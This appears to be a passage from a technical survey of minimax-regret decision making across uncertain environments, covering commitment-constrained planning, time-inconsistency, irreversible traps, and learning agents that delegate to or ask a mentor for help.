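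Their estimator works like a prediction market. Each model has a bettor who, if the model is true, gains when the market's forecasts fall outside the model's set. Another bettor, the pessimist, gains when the forecasts of earnings are too high. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can gain more than the market holds, so both kinds of error must stay small. For 1,000 models, 10,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.001$, $\beta$ is at most about 14.5 and $\alpha$ at most about 538. Adding $2T\delta = 20$ to $\alpha$, overestimation and the risk of failure contribute at most about 558 to regret, or 0.056 a round, not counting the term with the coefficient.

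The corresponding lower bound is weaker than for ordinary models. If the coefficient shrinks like $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, then, ignoring the difficulty of estimation, the upper bound grows as $T^{3/4}$ while the lower bound grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, the lower bound does not apply. The two bounds still determine whether regret can grow more slowly than some power of $T$ below 1, as long as the estimation errors also grow slowly enough.

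Appel and Kosoy also apply the method to tasks with $H$ steps, $S$ possible situations and $A$ actions. Ignoring logarithms, their regret bound over $T$ repetitions is $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, while the best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. If we ignore constants and differences in the scale of earnings as well, the new bound is lower only once $T$ exceeds $S^7A$, which is 50 million repetitions for 10 situations and 5 actions. The algorithm is also too slow to run on large problems, and it is not known whether a fast one can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ in this setting.

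## Planning many steps ahead under one of several sets of rules

In the repeated choices so far, an action affected earnings and evidence but left the same options open in the next round. Many actions also change the situation, and the standard model for this is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of situations, called states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the earnings and the probabilities of the next state for each action in each state. Each environment is now one such process, and the decision maker sees the current state but doesn't know which process is the true one. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) distinguishes stationary policies, which depend only on the current state, from history-dependent policies, which can use everything that has happened. The decision maker needs a history-dependent policy to learn which environment is true and act on it.

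### A promise to keep in every environment

Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017), in *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*, study a decision maker who has promised to be in a certain state at a certain time, such as having returned a shared tool by noon. The policy must keep this promise with at least a stated probability in every environment considered possible. They measure regret against the best policy that also keeps the promise.

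Their example, Twin-States, has two states and three actions:

| Earnings per round | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the other state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay and take the familiar action | 2 | 3 |
| Stay and take the uncertain action | 1, 3 or 5 | 0, 2 or 4 |

The uncertain action always earns the same amount in a given state, so one try reveals that amount. There are nine possible environments, one for each pair of amounts. The decision maker starts in A and has promised to end there with certainty.

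With 13 rounds, a good plan starts with the uncertain action in A. If it earns 3 or 5, the decision maker keeps repeating it. If it earns 1, the decision maker moves to B, tries the uncertain action there, uses whichever action is better in B, and spends the last round moving back to A. The plan's maximum regret is 5. For example, if the uncertain action earns 1 in A and 0 in B, the plan earns 28, while someone who knew the environment would have gone straight to B and earned 33.

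No policy that is optimal in one of the nine environments does nearly as well. Someone who knew the environment would have no reason to test anything, so these policies never adjust to what their actions reveal. The best of them takes the uncertain action in A in every round. If that action earns 1 in A and 4 in B, the policy earns 13 when 44 was possible, a regret of 31. A search for a good hedge must therefore include policies that aren't optimal in any of the environments.

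Reducing regret one round at a time fails for a different reason. The greedy policy picks the action that could fall least short of the best action in the current round. It sensibly tries the uncertain action in A first, because that action can fall short by at most 1, while the familiar one can fall short by 3. But after earning 1, it takes the familiar action in A forever. It never moves to B, however many rounds remain, because moving earns nothing in the round of the move.

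Zhang and colleagues compared these policies with ones that their algorithm had planned in advance. They varied how many rounds of results a planned policy could react to:

| Maximum regret | 5 rounds | 9 rounds | 13 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy taken from a single environment | 7 | 19 | 31 |
| Greedy | 5 | 13 | 21 |
| Planned, no reaction to results | 6 | 15 | 22 |
| Planned, reacts to the first one or two rounds | 3 | 8 | 11 |
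| Planned, reacts to three or more rounds | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The greedy figures appear to leave out the last round's earnings. The rule as defined gives 2 less in each column, which doesn't change the overall conclusion.

The third row is a hedge without learning. One schedule that achieves 22 takes the uncertain action in A five times and the familiar action in B six times, whatever the results. Reacting to the first result halves the regret. Reacting to three rounds halves it again, because trying the uncertain action in A, moving to B and trying it there takes three rounds.

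The maximum regret rises above 5 at longer horizons. When the uncertain action earns 3 in A, the 13-round plan never visits B, where the action might earn 4. The possible loss from staying in A grows with the horizon, until a test in B becomes worthwhile. The test takes three rounds (going, trying and returning) that could each have earned 3 in A. For policies that don't randomise, the maximum regret therefore reaches 9 at 17 rounds and stays there.

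### Randomising over a test

Every environment in Twin-States is deterministic, yet the policy with the lowest maximum regret may have to randomise. With only two rounds, a trip to B earns nothing, so the only decision is when to try the uncertain action in A. Trying it first has a regret of 1 if it earns 1 and 0 if it earns 5, and no deterministic policy has a lower maximum regret. But a decision maker who tries it first with probability 6/7, and otherwise takes the familiar action twice, has an expected regret of 6/7 in both cases. If the uncertain action earns 1, the regret is 1 with probability 6/7, and if it earns 5, the regret is 6 with probability 1/7.

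This repeats the lopsided fallback case, with the test as the fallback. The decision maker accepts a one-in-seven chance of losing 6 in one environment to save an average of 1/7 in another. The result shows that a search restricted to deterministic policies can miss the minimum, but few people would want to use this lottery.

### Changing the plan without breaking the promise

A decision maker who learns something along the way will want to plan again from the current state. If the original requirement was to succeed with 80 percent probability, it may be impossible to meet at every later point. For example, a plan might have a 75 percent chance of reaching a good state, from which success is certain, and otherwise reach a bad state, from which the best chance of success is 20 percent. The plan's overall chance of success is exactly 80 percent (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8), but no new plan made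 from the bad state can meet the requirement.

Zhang and colleagues solve this by updating the promise. At each point, they calculate the old plan's chance of success from there in each remaining environment, and require the new plan to do at least as well. The old plan always meets this requirement, so a suitable new plan always exists, and the original promise holds for the whole process. In Twin-States, a policy that plans only one round ahead but replans after each round has the same maximum regret of 5 as one that plans three rounds ahead at the start.

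Another test used a maze in which an unknown number of cells are slippery, so that moves from them succeed only 80 percent of the time. Each round spent in one cell earns a reward of 1, but the decision maker has promised to be in another cell after ten rounds with a probability of at least 60 percent. Replanning lowered the maximum regret when the policy could react to only a few rounds. It didn't help when the first plan already covered many rounds, because by then the decision maker was usually in a corridor where it could learn nothing more about the slippery cells.

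### Why hedging cannot go situation by situation

Planning again requires choosing which regret to minimise. Applying minimax regret afresh in each situation, to the environments that are still possible, can go badly wrong. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example.

There are two environments, A and B. The decision maker first sees a signal that names the true environment 99 percent of the time, then must bet 100 dollars on which environment it is. The regrets of the four deterministic plans are:

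| Regret in dollars | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Always bet on A | 0 | 200 |
| Bet on the environment the signal names | 2 | 2 |
| Bet on the other environment | 198 | 198 |
| Always bet on B | 200 | 0 |

Following the signal has a maximum regret of 2 dollars. A wrong bet loses 200 dollars and the total variation distance between the signals is 0.98, so the two-point bound is also 2 dollars and no plan can do better.

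Now suppose the decision maker applies minimax regret only after seeing the signal. If the signal indicates A, B is still possible, so betting on A has a regret of 200 dollars in environment B, and betting on B has the same regret in environment A. Because both bets are equally bad when wrong, minimizing the maximum regret means tossing a coin. The same is true after the other signal. The regret is therefore 100 dollars in both environments, fifty times that of following the signal.

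The step-by-step calculation goes wrong because it leaves out how rarely the misleading signal occurs. In environment B, the signal indicates A only once in a hundred times, so betting on A after it adds 2 dollars to the average regret there. But the calculation uses the full 200 dollars once the signal has arrived. The whole plan is already hedged because it bets on A after one signal and on B after the other, and hedging again after each signal ignores the evidence the signal provides.

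A Bayesian who starts at even odds does not have this problem. After either signal, the odds are 99 to 1, and the best bet is the one in the plan. According to *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013), Epstein and Le Breton showed that the problem arises for essentially every rule that does not maximise expected earnings. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) gives another example, in which the minimax rule chosen before an observation differs from the one chosen afterwards, which mixes two answers equally. Such reversals are a serious drawback of minimax regret in long problems, because a decision maker who uses it must be able to stick to a plan even if the same rule, applied later, would favour abandoning it.

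### Partial remedies

Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, look for ways to reduce the conflict. One is to give each environment a weight that rises or falls with how well it predicted the evidence, and to multiply regret by that weight, instead of tracking only whether the environment is still possible. For example, suppose someone knows that a coin's chance of heads lies between 25 and 75 percent and flips it a hundred times. Without weights, if this person updates each possible bias separately, every bias in the range remains possible, and the person learns nothing from the flips about the next one.

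In the betting example, suppose both environments start with a weight of 1. After a signal that indicates A, A keeps its weight and B's falls to about 0.01. A bet on A now has a weighted regret of about 2 dollars, compared with 200 for a bet on B, so a decision maker who must choose one bet chooses A. One who can mix the two bets puts 99 percent on A, and the regret of the whole plan is 3.96 dollars, far closer to 2 than to 100.

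Reversals can also happen when nothing has been learned, because minimax regret depends on which options are available. The baker who planned to bring half rye, for example, would bring more rye after running out of flour for buns, even without any news about the town. Halpern and Leung prove that this cannot happen if the decision maker keeps comparing results with options that earlier actions have ruled out. They think this may explain why people compare a new job with careers they could have chosen years ago. Considering these lost options can help, even though it sounds irrational. In their example, it keeps a student with an exam in two days from procrastinating, as the student would if they ignored those options.

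Including the lost options when new information arrives is necessary but not sufficient to prevent reversals. Another condition that helps is *rectangularity*, which roughly means that any belief about the next observation can be combined with any belief about what follows. In the betting example, this would allow the environment to change after the signal, so the signal would be worthless and a coin toss would be correct. Halpern and Leung note that practical problems often don't satisfy the condition. An unknown but fixed environment clearly doesn't, because the same unknown fact determines both the signal and the result of the bet.

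Beukman and colleagues instead keep the original hedge and improve behaviour elsewhere. Suppose one of 64 levers is correct. In some environments the decision maker is told which it is, and pulling it earns 1, while pulling any other lever loses 1. In the rest, the answer is hidden and the stakes are ten times higher. Guessing at random when the answer is hidden has an average regret of about 19.7, and no policy can have a lower maximum regret. When the answer is visible, even pulling a wrong lever every time has a regret of only 2. A policy can therefore ignore the visible answer and still minimise maximum regret.

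The refinement first finds a minimax-regret policy and the environments where its regret is highest. It fixes the policy's behaviour after every history possible in those environments. It then minimises the maximum regret in the remaining environments by changing behaviour only after other histories, and repeats the process until no environments are left. The overall maximum regret never rises. Beukman and colleagues trained programs on the lever problem with and without the refinement. Both programs guessed at random when the answer was hidden, but only the one trained with the refinement learned to pull the correct lever when the answer was visible.

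### Mixing actions or mixing policies

When each market day stood alone, the baker earned the same on average by tossing a coin every morning as by alternating between breads. When a task takes several steps, it can matter enormously whether the decision maker randomizes at each step or once for the whole task. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, give an example with two actions, A and B. In environment 1, the decision maker earns a reward after taking A $k$ times in a row, and a single B leads back to the start. In environment 2, the roles of A and B are swapped.

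The best policy in environment 1 is to always choose A, and in environment 2 it is to always choose B. Suppose the decision maker thinks both environments equally likely and uses Thompson sampling to pick one of these policies afresh at each step. Each action is then A or B with equal probability. Runs of fewer than $k$ identical actions earn nothing in either environment, so they provide no evidence and the odds stay even. The decision maker learns something only after $k$ identical actions in a row, which takes $2^k-1$ actions on average. Deliberately choosing A $k$ times in a row takes only $k$ actions, and it either earns the reward or rules out environment 1.

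The remedy is to draw a policy and keep it for $k$ steps. In the first $k$ steps, each action still has a probability of one half at every step, just as with a new draw each time. The difference is that the draws now agree with each other. For $k = 10$:

| New draw every | Average actions until the environment is known |
|---|---|
| Step | 1,023 |
| 2 steps | 62 |
| 5 steps | 15 |
| 10 steps | 10 |

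Holding each draw for just a few steps gives most of the gain. Thompson sampling didn't need this in the two-armed bandit, because a single pull of the unknown arm gave evidence. A decision maker who holds a draw for too long continues with a bad policy after the evidence counts against it. The right length depends on how many steps a test needs, so mixing policies sensibly requires some idea of what an informative test looks like.

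Ortega and Braun also describe a harder version in which the required run grows to $10\sqrt{t}$ actions by step $t$. Taking the same action from the start works after 100 steps, when the required run is also 100. Someone who redraws at every step will almost certainly never learn the environment, because the required run soon grows too long to occur by chance. Ortega and Braun point out that learning by random draws depends on being able to recover from early mistakes. In both versions, a wrong action only delays the reward, but if it were irreversible, even a well-planned test would be dangerous.

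### Evidence the decision maker did not keep

A policy needs memory to act on past evidence, but *Robust Markov Decision Processes* notes that history-dependent policies may be hard to store and use. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, study memoryless policies for cases where the decision maker will learn the true environment just before starting. For example, a rescue team might prepare for several possible patterns of blocked roads and inspect the area on arrival. In the paper's experiments, adding a second policy reduced maximum regret more than any later addition, often to nearly zero.

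The policies considered here have no memory, because a single policy with memory could work out which environment it is in and then switch, which would make it several policies in one. Even finding one deterministic policy without memory that has the lowest maximum regret is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Finding the best policy for a single known environment is comparatively easy.

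A proof by Zhang and colleagues contains a small example of how forgetting can increase regret. It can be described as a building with two corridors that lead to the same room. The decision maker enters the left corridor 90 percent of the time in environment 1 and 10 percent of the time in environment 2. The room has two buttons, one that earns 1 in environment 1 and one that earns 1 in environment 2. Someone who remembers the corridor can press the button for the environment where that corridor is more likely, and has a regret of 0.1 in either environment. Someone who knows only the current room and which environments are still possible has a regret of at least 0.5 in one of them.

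Both decision makers saw the same evidence, and neither corridor rules out an environment. When they choose, the total variation distance between the environments is 0.8 for the first decision maker and 0 for the second, as it would be without any corridors. Forgetting can therefore make two environments indistinguishable even after the decision maker has seen good evidence. A policy that keeps updating its list of possible environments can also do worse than one that stops earlier, if each update overwrites the last observation. In this example, one update gives a maximum regret of 0.1 and two give 0.5.

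Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, calculates how much regret forgetting must cause. The decision maker bets on whether an event will happen and succeeds if the bet is right. If the event has probability $p$, the *margin* is $m = |p - 1/2|$. The better bet succeeds with probability $1/2 + m$ and the worse one with probability $1/2 - m$. A policy that puts weight $w$ on the worse bet therefore succeeds with probability $1/2 + m - 2mw$. *Normalised regret*, written $\delta$, is the share of the best possible success rate that the policy loses:

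$$\delta = \frac{2mw}{1/2+m} = w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

At a margin of 0.25, the fraction is 2/3. A policy with a normalised regret of 0.1 on such a bet therefore puts 15 percent of its weight on the wrong side. To have low regret on bets with a large margin, a policy must put nearly all its weight on the right side, however the decision maker chooses.

Now take two histories that end with the same observation. After the first, the event has a probability of 75 percent, and after the second, 25 percent, so the margin is 0.25 in both cases but the right bets are opposite. If both histories leave the decision maker in the same memory state, the policy must bet on the event with the same probability $q$ after each. The weight on the wrong bet is then $1-q$ after the first history and $q$ after the second. The average normalised regret is

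$$\frac12\left[\frac23(1-q)+\frac23 q\right] = \frac13$$

for every $q$. Someone who remembered which history had occurred would have no regret at all. Mixing the bets evenly reduces the larger of the two regrets from 2/3 to 1/3, but it cannot reduce the average.

Nayebi extends this to many pairs of histories and many bets. When the margins are at least 0.25, average normalised regret is at least a third of the fraction of cases in which the decision maker confuses histories that need opposite bets. Keeping average normalised regret to 0.05 therefore requires confusing them in at most 15 percent of cases. Distinctions with small margins matter much less. At a margin of 0.05, always confusing the two histories gives an average normalised regret of only about 0.09, so limited memory is better used for differences that strongly change which bet is right.

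## A first move that cannot be undone

Neither memory nor planning helps when the first action determines everything that follows. For example, suppose some settlers are on a ridge between two valleys, and the slopes are too steep to climb back up. One valley is fertile and yields 1 a day forever, while the other is barren and yields nothing, but they look the same from the ridge.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses a pair of environments like this to show that low regret can be impossible even when there are only two possibilities. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Suppose the settlers have $T$ days and go east on the first morning with probability $p$. Their regret is $(1-p)T$ if the eastern valley is fertile and $pT$ if the western one is. The two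 add up to $T$, so

$$\text{maximum regret} = \max\{(1-p)T,\; pT\} \;\ge\; \frac{T}{2}.$$

This is the single-choice bound again, except that a wrong choice now loses an amount that grows with the horizon. The settlers find out on the first day which valley was fertile, but by then they can't use the answer. The worst regret per round stays at one half however long the horizon, whereas with two nearly equal arms it fell towards zero as the horizon grew.

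A set of environments is *learnable* if some policy's regret per round falls to zero in every one of them as the horizon grows. The pair of environments here is not learnable, although each is learnable by itself, because "go east" has no regret in one and "go west" has none in the other.

The regret comes from not knowing which environment the settlers are in, not from the danger itself. If a landslide buried one valley at random after they had climbed down, there would be only one environment. The best policy in it would earn $T/2$ on average. Going east would earn the same, so it would have no regret.

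Whether a mistake counts as a trap also depends on the horizon. If the settlers could cut a path out of the barren valley in 900 days, that would hardly help them over a horizon of 1,000 days, but over 100,000 days it would make choosing the wrong valley a minor setback.

### Staying on the ridge

Now suppose the settlers can stay on the ridge, where hunting brings in $w < 1$ a day. The value of this fallback depends on whether they can learn anything from there.

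If they can't, a day on the ridge leaves them with the same problem and one day fewer. Let $N$ be the number of days they wait before climbing down. Its distribution is the same in both environments, because they see the same things in both. Each day of waiting loses $1-w$ in either environment, and each day after the descent loses 1 in one of them, so the two regrets add up to

$$2(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}[N] + \mathbb{E}[T-N] \;=\; T + (1-2w)\,\mathbb{E}[N].$$

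The settlers should toss a coin and leave at once if $w$ is below one half, and never leave if it is above one half. Waiting for a while and then guessing is never better than both. Staying for good lowers the loss per day, but the total still grows without limit. With $w = 0.8$, its regret is 200 over 1,000 days and 2,000 over 10,000.

The answer changes completely if the ridge offers even weak evidence. Suppose one flock of birds passes each day and heads for the fertile valley 55 percent of the time. The settlers count the flocks and climb down into whichever valley is ahead by a set number. With $w = 0.5$, the regrets are roughly:

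| Horizon in days | Regret if the birds carry no information | Lead that the settlers wait for | Regret if the birds are a clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 18 flocks | 110 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 30 flocks | 170 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 41 flocks | 230 |

In the last column, each tenfold increase in the horizon adds only about 60 to the regret, much as in the two-armed bandit. The pair of environments is now learnable, although the valleys are as dangerous as before.

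The settlers may not know whether the birds are a clue. Suppose $w$ is only 0.2, so that guessing at once would be right if there were nothing to learn. If they wait for a lead of 30 flocks and the birds turn out to fly at random, they wait 900 days on average. Over 10,000 days this raises their regret from 5,000 to 5,270. The increase is small compared with the 5,000, most of which they could avoid if the birds are a clue. Waiting therefore makes sense even when the evidence may never come, as long as they limit the wait.

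### Optimal in the end

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies a weaker requirement than low regret, which is that an agent act optimally in the limit. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the difference between its expected future reward and the highest expected future reward possible from the same position shrinks to zero with probability 1.

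An agent can meet this standard even after falling into a trap. Settlers in the barren valley meet it perfectly, because every action there earns nothing, so none is better than another. The standard is much weaker than low regret, which compares an agent with the best it could have done from the start. Even so, Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent that meets it will almost certainly end up destroyed or incapacitated.

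The proof uses another pair of environments that look the same. Suppose a machine has a useless button that has a 1 percent chance of destroying it at each press, and the machine has survived 1,000 presses and stopped for good. A second environment is identical until the 1,001st press, which brings the highest possible reward for ever. The machine's history is the same in both environments, so it never presses again in the second one either, and there it always does worse than it could. An asymptotically optimal machine therefore can't stop after 1,000 presses or, by the same argument, after any other number.

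Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma. It covers any course of action a program could specify, in any recognisable situation that keeps coming up. If each attempt carries a risk of at least $\varepsilon$, the chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For the button, this bound is 37 percent after 100 presses and 0.004 percent after 1,000.

There are two exceptions. First, rewards may be permanently close to the maximum, so the agent has nothing better to look for. The theorem assumes that the true environment doesn't allow this. Second, destruction may stop being accessible, meaning that the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity with at least some fixed chance of causing it. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an autopilot that couldn't crash its plane if it tried would have lost most of its abilities. They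 accept that the word doesn't fit a chess program, which could never destroy itself.

A version of the result holds for agents that are optimal only on average over time. Neither version specifies when the predicted outcome will occur, so an agent could work well for centuries first. The theorem also requires the optimality guarantee to cover every computable environment, including absurd ones in which the 1,001st press leads to paradise. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful. Most people make the same choice and so give up asymptotic optimality.

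### Assuming that there are no traps

Theorists disagree about what to give up, but they usually assume that there are no traps. In one version of this assumption, the decision maker can get from any state to any other. In another, the task is split into episodes, and everything returns to the start after each one.

With resets, a trap costs one episode and leaves the rest of the future intact. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* gives an example. In *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026), each episode lasts $H$ steps and opens with a choice among $d-1$ actions. An invalid action leads to a "cemetery" state, where the learner earns nothing for the rest of the episode. Over $T$ episodes, every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least

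$$\frac{H}{4}\min\{T,\,d-1\}.$$

For ten actions and 100 steps, this is 250. If only one action is valid, a learner who tries them in random order fails 4.5 times on average, for an average regret of 450. Neither figure is larger for a million episodes than for a thousand. The settlers would be in the same position if they could send a scout into one valley and wait for a signal.

A third version redefines regret by comparing the learner with the best policy in the situations the learner has reached, taking earlier mistakes as given. Plaut and colleagues object that under this definition an agent in Hell counts as a success. Kosoy makes a similar complaint about the whole approach, which treats mistakes either as never fatal or as acceptable in large numbers during training. That is fine for a board game or a good simulator, but not for surgery or a spacecraft whose conditions no simulator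 fully reproduces.

### Trusting a prior

A decision maker can instead drop the guarantee and use the Bayesian rule. Settlers who think the eastern valley is fertile with probability 0.7 go east. Their expected regret is $0.3T$, but they have no guarantee if the western valley is the fertile one.

Such a decision maker may stop exploring, which is why the theorem on eventual optimality does not apply to it. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The familiar one always earns 1/2. The other either earns 0 forever or earns 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the first possibility and spreads the rest over the possible starting rounds, with early ones more likely. It values a reward in each round at 90 percent of the same reward one round earlier.

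Trying the new action at the very start is worth it. It has a probability of 1/4 of paying already, and the plan "try once, then go back if it fails" is worth

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875,$$

compared with 0.5 for never trying. If the agent tries again in round 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will never pay rises to at least 102/103. The value of any later attempt is then at most about 0.455, so the agent gives up for good. If the action would have started to pay in round 150, the agent loses half of what it could have earned in every round from then on. Cohen and colleagues think that giving up is reasonable all the same, in light of what happens to agents that never do.

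As in the single choice, the decision then depends on the prior. Suppose an untested action would permanently either raise earnings from 0.5 to 0.6 or reduce them to zero. If we ignore earnings in the test round, a Bayesian tries the action only if the good case has a probability above 5/6. A Bayesian who thinks it less likely refuses, and never finds out whether that was right. A prior that assigns a small chance of disaster to every unfamiliar action could stop a Bayesian from trying any of them, and so from learning what they do.

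Using a prior is still the most sensible choice for a decision maker who has good grounds for the probabilities and nobody to ask. But it does not address how to do tolerably well whichever environment is the true one.

### Someone who already knows

Suppose the settlers meet a shepherd who has lived in the area for years. The shepherd says "east" if the eastern valley is fertile and "west" otherwise. Asking this one question raises the total variation distance between the two environments from 0 to 1 before anyone enters either valley. The regret falls from $T/2$ to zero.

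The earlier bound assumed that the settlers could get evidence only from their own actions, and that only the irreversible actions were informative. The shepherd's answer is evidence from someone else's past, and it is as informative as a day on the ridge with perfectly reliable birds.

The settlers need to know that the shepherd is reliable. Suppose they think the shepherd might mislead strangers. The answer "east" then fits a fertile eastern valley with an honest shepherd and a fertile western valley with a dishonest one equally well. The total variation distance between those two environments is 0, and the maximum regret is back at $T/2$. So using outside knowledge still requires an assumption, but the settlers may be able to check the shepherd's record, while they can't check anything about the valleys.

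A long task involves many such decisions, and the learner can't ask about all of them. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor act in its place, which it does more often the more it expects to learn. In the long run, it earns at least as much as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. Both results hold in any computable environment, including those with traps, if the agent doesn't look too far ahead. The "Try Everything" lemma doesn't apply to Mentee because it aims to match the mentor, who has never tried everything either. However, Mentee is an idealised agent, since it weighs up every computable environment at once.

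Alternatively, the agent could act freely while the mentor vetoes dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if the mentor can recognise danger when it comes up, but they doubt that mentors always can. An experienced mentor may avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and could then fail to see the danger when an agent begins one.

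### An agent that delegates

Kosoy gives the first regret bound for this kind of arrangement. In each round, the agent either acts or delegates to an advisor, and it sees what the advisor does and what follows. It starts with $N$ hypotheses, each specifying how the environment works and how the advisor behaves in it. The environments have finitely many states and actions.

The advisor must be *sane*, meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it takes a long-term optimal action with probability above some $\epsilon$. This requires little skill. In an ordinary five-armed bandit, where no action is a trap, an advisor that picks arms at random is sane for any $\epsilon$ below one fifth. If an agent always delegated to this advisor, its regret would grow in proportion to the horizon, so the agent has to do better than its advisor.

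The algorithm is a cautious form of Thompson sampling:

1. Draw a hypothesis according to its current probability, and follow its best policy for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Before each action, check every hypothesis that remains. If the advisor might take this action in this state under all of them, the action is safe, because a sane advisor takes only safe actions. In that case, take it.
3. If the advisor would never take it under at least one remaining hypothesis, delegate.
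4. Update the probabilities, and discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$.

In the settlers' case, the advisor goes east under the first of two hypotheses and west under the second. Suppose the agent draws the first. It wants to go east, but the advisor would never do so under the second hypothesis, so the agent delegates. The advisor goes east, which rules out the second hypothesis after a single delegation and with no regret.

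In general, the agent can't delegate for long without getting evidence. If it has drawn the true hypothesis, the advisor takes the best action under that hypothesis with probability above $\epsilon$. Once the advisor does, the agent can rule out every hypothesis under which the advisor would never take that action. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, this takes fewer than ten delegations on average.

Kosoy discounts rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per round, so $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the horizon. The total regret is at most of order $h^{3/4}$, and the number of delegations is of order $h^{1/4}$ with high probability. Ignoring the other factors, a horizon of 10,000 rounds gives 10 delegations and a regret of 1,000, and a horizon of 100 million rounds gives 100 delegations and a regret of 1 million.

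The other factors are large. The full bound on regret is a constant times

$$h^{3/4}\left(N^6 \ln N\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}+|A|\right)(\bar t+1)\right)^{1/4},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\bar t$ measures how costly a mistake can be when it isn't fatal. With 100 hypotheses, $N^6$ is a trillion. If the constant is 1, the bound is no better than the trivial limit of 1 a round until the horizon exceeds a trillion rounds. The result therefore shows that learning is possible in principle but doesn't tell anyone how long it would take in practice.

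The agent is also not perfectly safe. When it discards an unlikely hypothesis, it accepts a small risk that the hypothesis was true and that the next action is a trap. It must accept some risk because an agent that insisted on certainty might delegate forever. Kosoy sets the threshold for discarding a hypothesis in proportion to $h^{-1/4}$, so the risk shrinks as the horizon $h$ grows and more is at stake.

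### Asking in unfamiliar situations

A list of hypotheses and a finite set of states are strong assumptions, because in the real world hardly any situation occurs twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace them with a notion of similarity. They describe each situation $x$ by $n$ numbers, and write $\mu(x,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ avoids a catastrophe there. If $m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, they assume *local generalisation*:

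$$\big|\mu(x,m(x)) - \mu(x,m(x'))\big| \;\le\; L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Following the advice for one situation in a similar one is nearly as safe as following the right advice. Suppose a doctor has said what to do about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, and the next patient has a 3.1 mm spot. If $L$ is 0.1 per millimetre, reusing the doctor's advice changes the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at most one percentage point.

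The learner never sees these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all $T$ rounds without a catastrophe, minus the learner's chance. This total must fall to zero, which is far stricter than the usual requirement that average regret per round fall to zero. Over 10,000 rounds, a risk of 1 percent per round makes a catastrophe practically certain, while a risk of one in a million leaves a 99 percent chance of survival.

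Similarity alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the learner asks in a shrinking share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. Their construction divides a line of situations into sections. In each section one of two actions is right, and knowing which one doesn't help in the next section. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and $L = 1$, at least 90 percent of the sections never get a question, and there the learner can only guess. Each mistake carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average, but the learner makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

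The learner therefore also needs some regularity in the mentor's policy. Plaut and colleagues assume that the policy belongs to a known class with a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of situations for which the policies in the class can produce every combination of yes-or-no answers. Rules of the form "operate on spots above a certain size" have dimension 1, because no cut-off would lead a surgeon to operate on the smaller of two spots and leave the larger. They also assume that no small range of situations comes up far more often than its size would suggest. If situations can come up in any order, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

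Under these assumptions, the learner can combine an ordinary learning algorithm with requests for help:

1. Keep a weight on each policy that the mentor might be following, and use the weights to propose an action.
2. Find the most similar past situation in which the learner asked for help and the mentor chose this same action.
3. If that situation is further away than a threshold, ask, and do what the mentor says.
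4. Otherwise take the proposed action. Now and then, ask anyway, and lower the weight of every policy that would have given a different answer.

The occasional questions in step 4 keep the number of mistakes small, and the familiarity test in step 3 limits how dangerous each mistake can be. If each situation is described by one number and there are a million rounds, the learner asks about 100,000 questions, and its chance of a catastrophe exceeds the mentor's by about 1 percentage point. These figures leave out constants and logarithms.

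### From survival to earnings

A learner could avoid catastrophe and still earn nothing. The 2024 paper ended with the question of whether a learner could also earn nearly as much as the mentor when some actions are irreversible and there is only one attempt. A year later, Plaut and colleagues answered yes, with essentially the same algorithm. In this version, the learner and the mentor start from the same state and then act separately, and regret is the difference between their total earnings. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the learner's regret includes the whole gap in earnings, even if it acts as well as possible in Hell.

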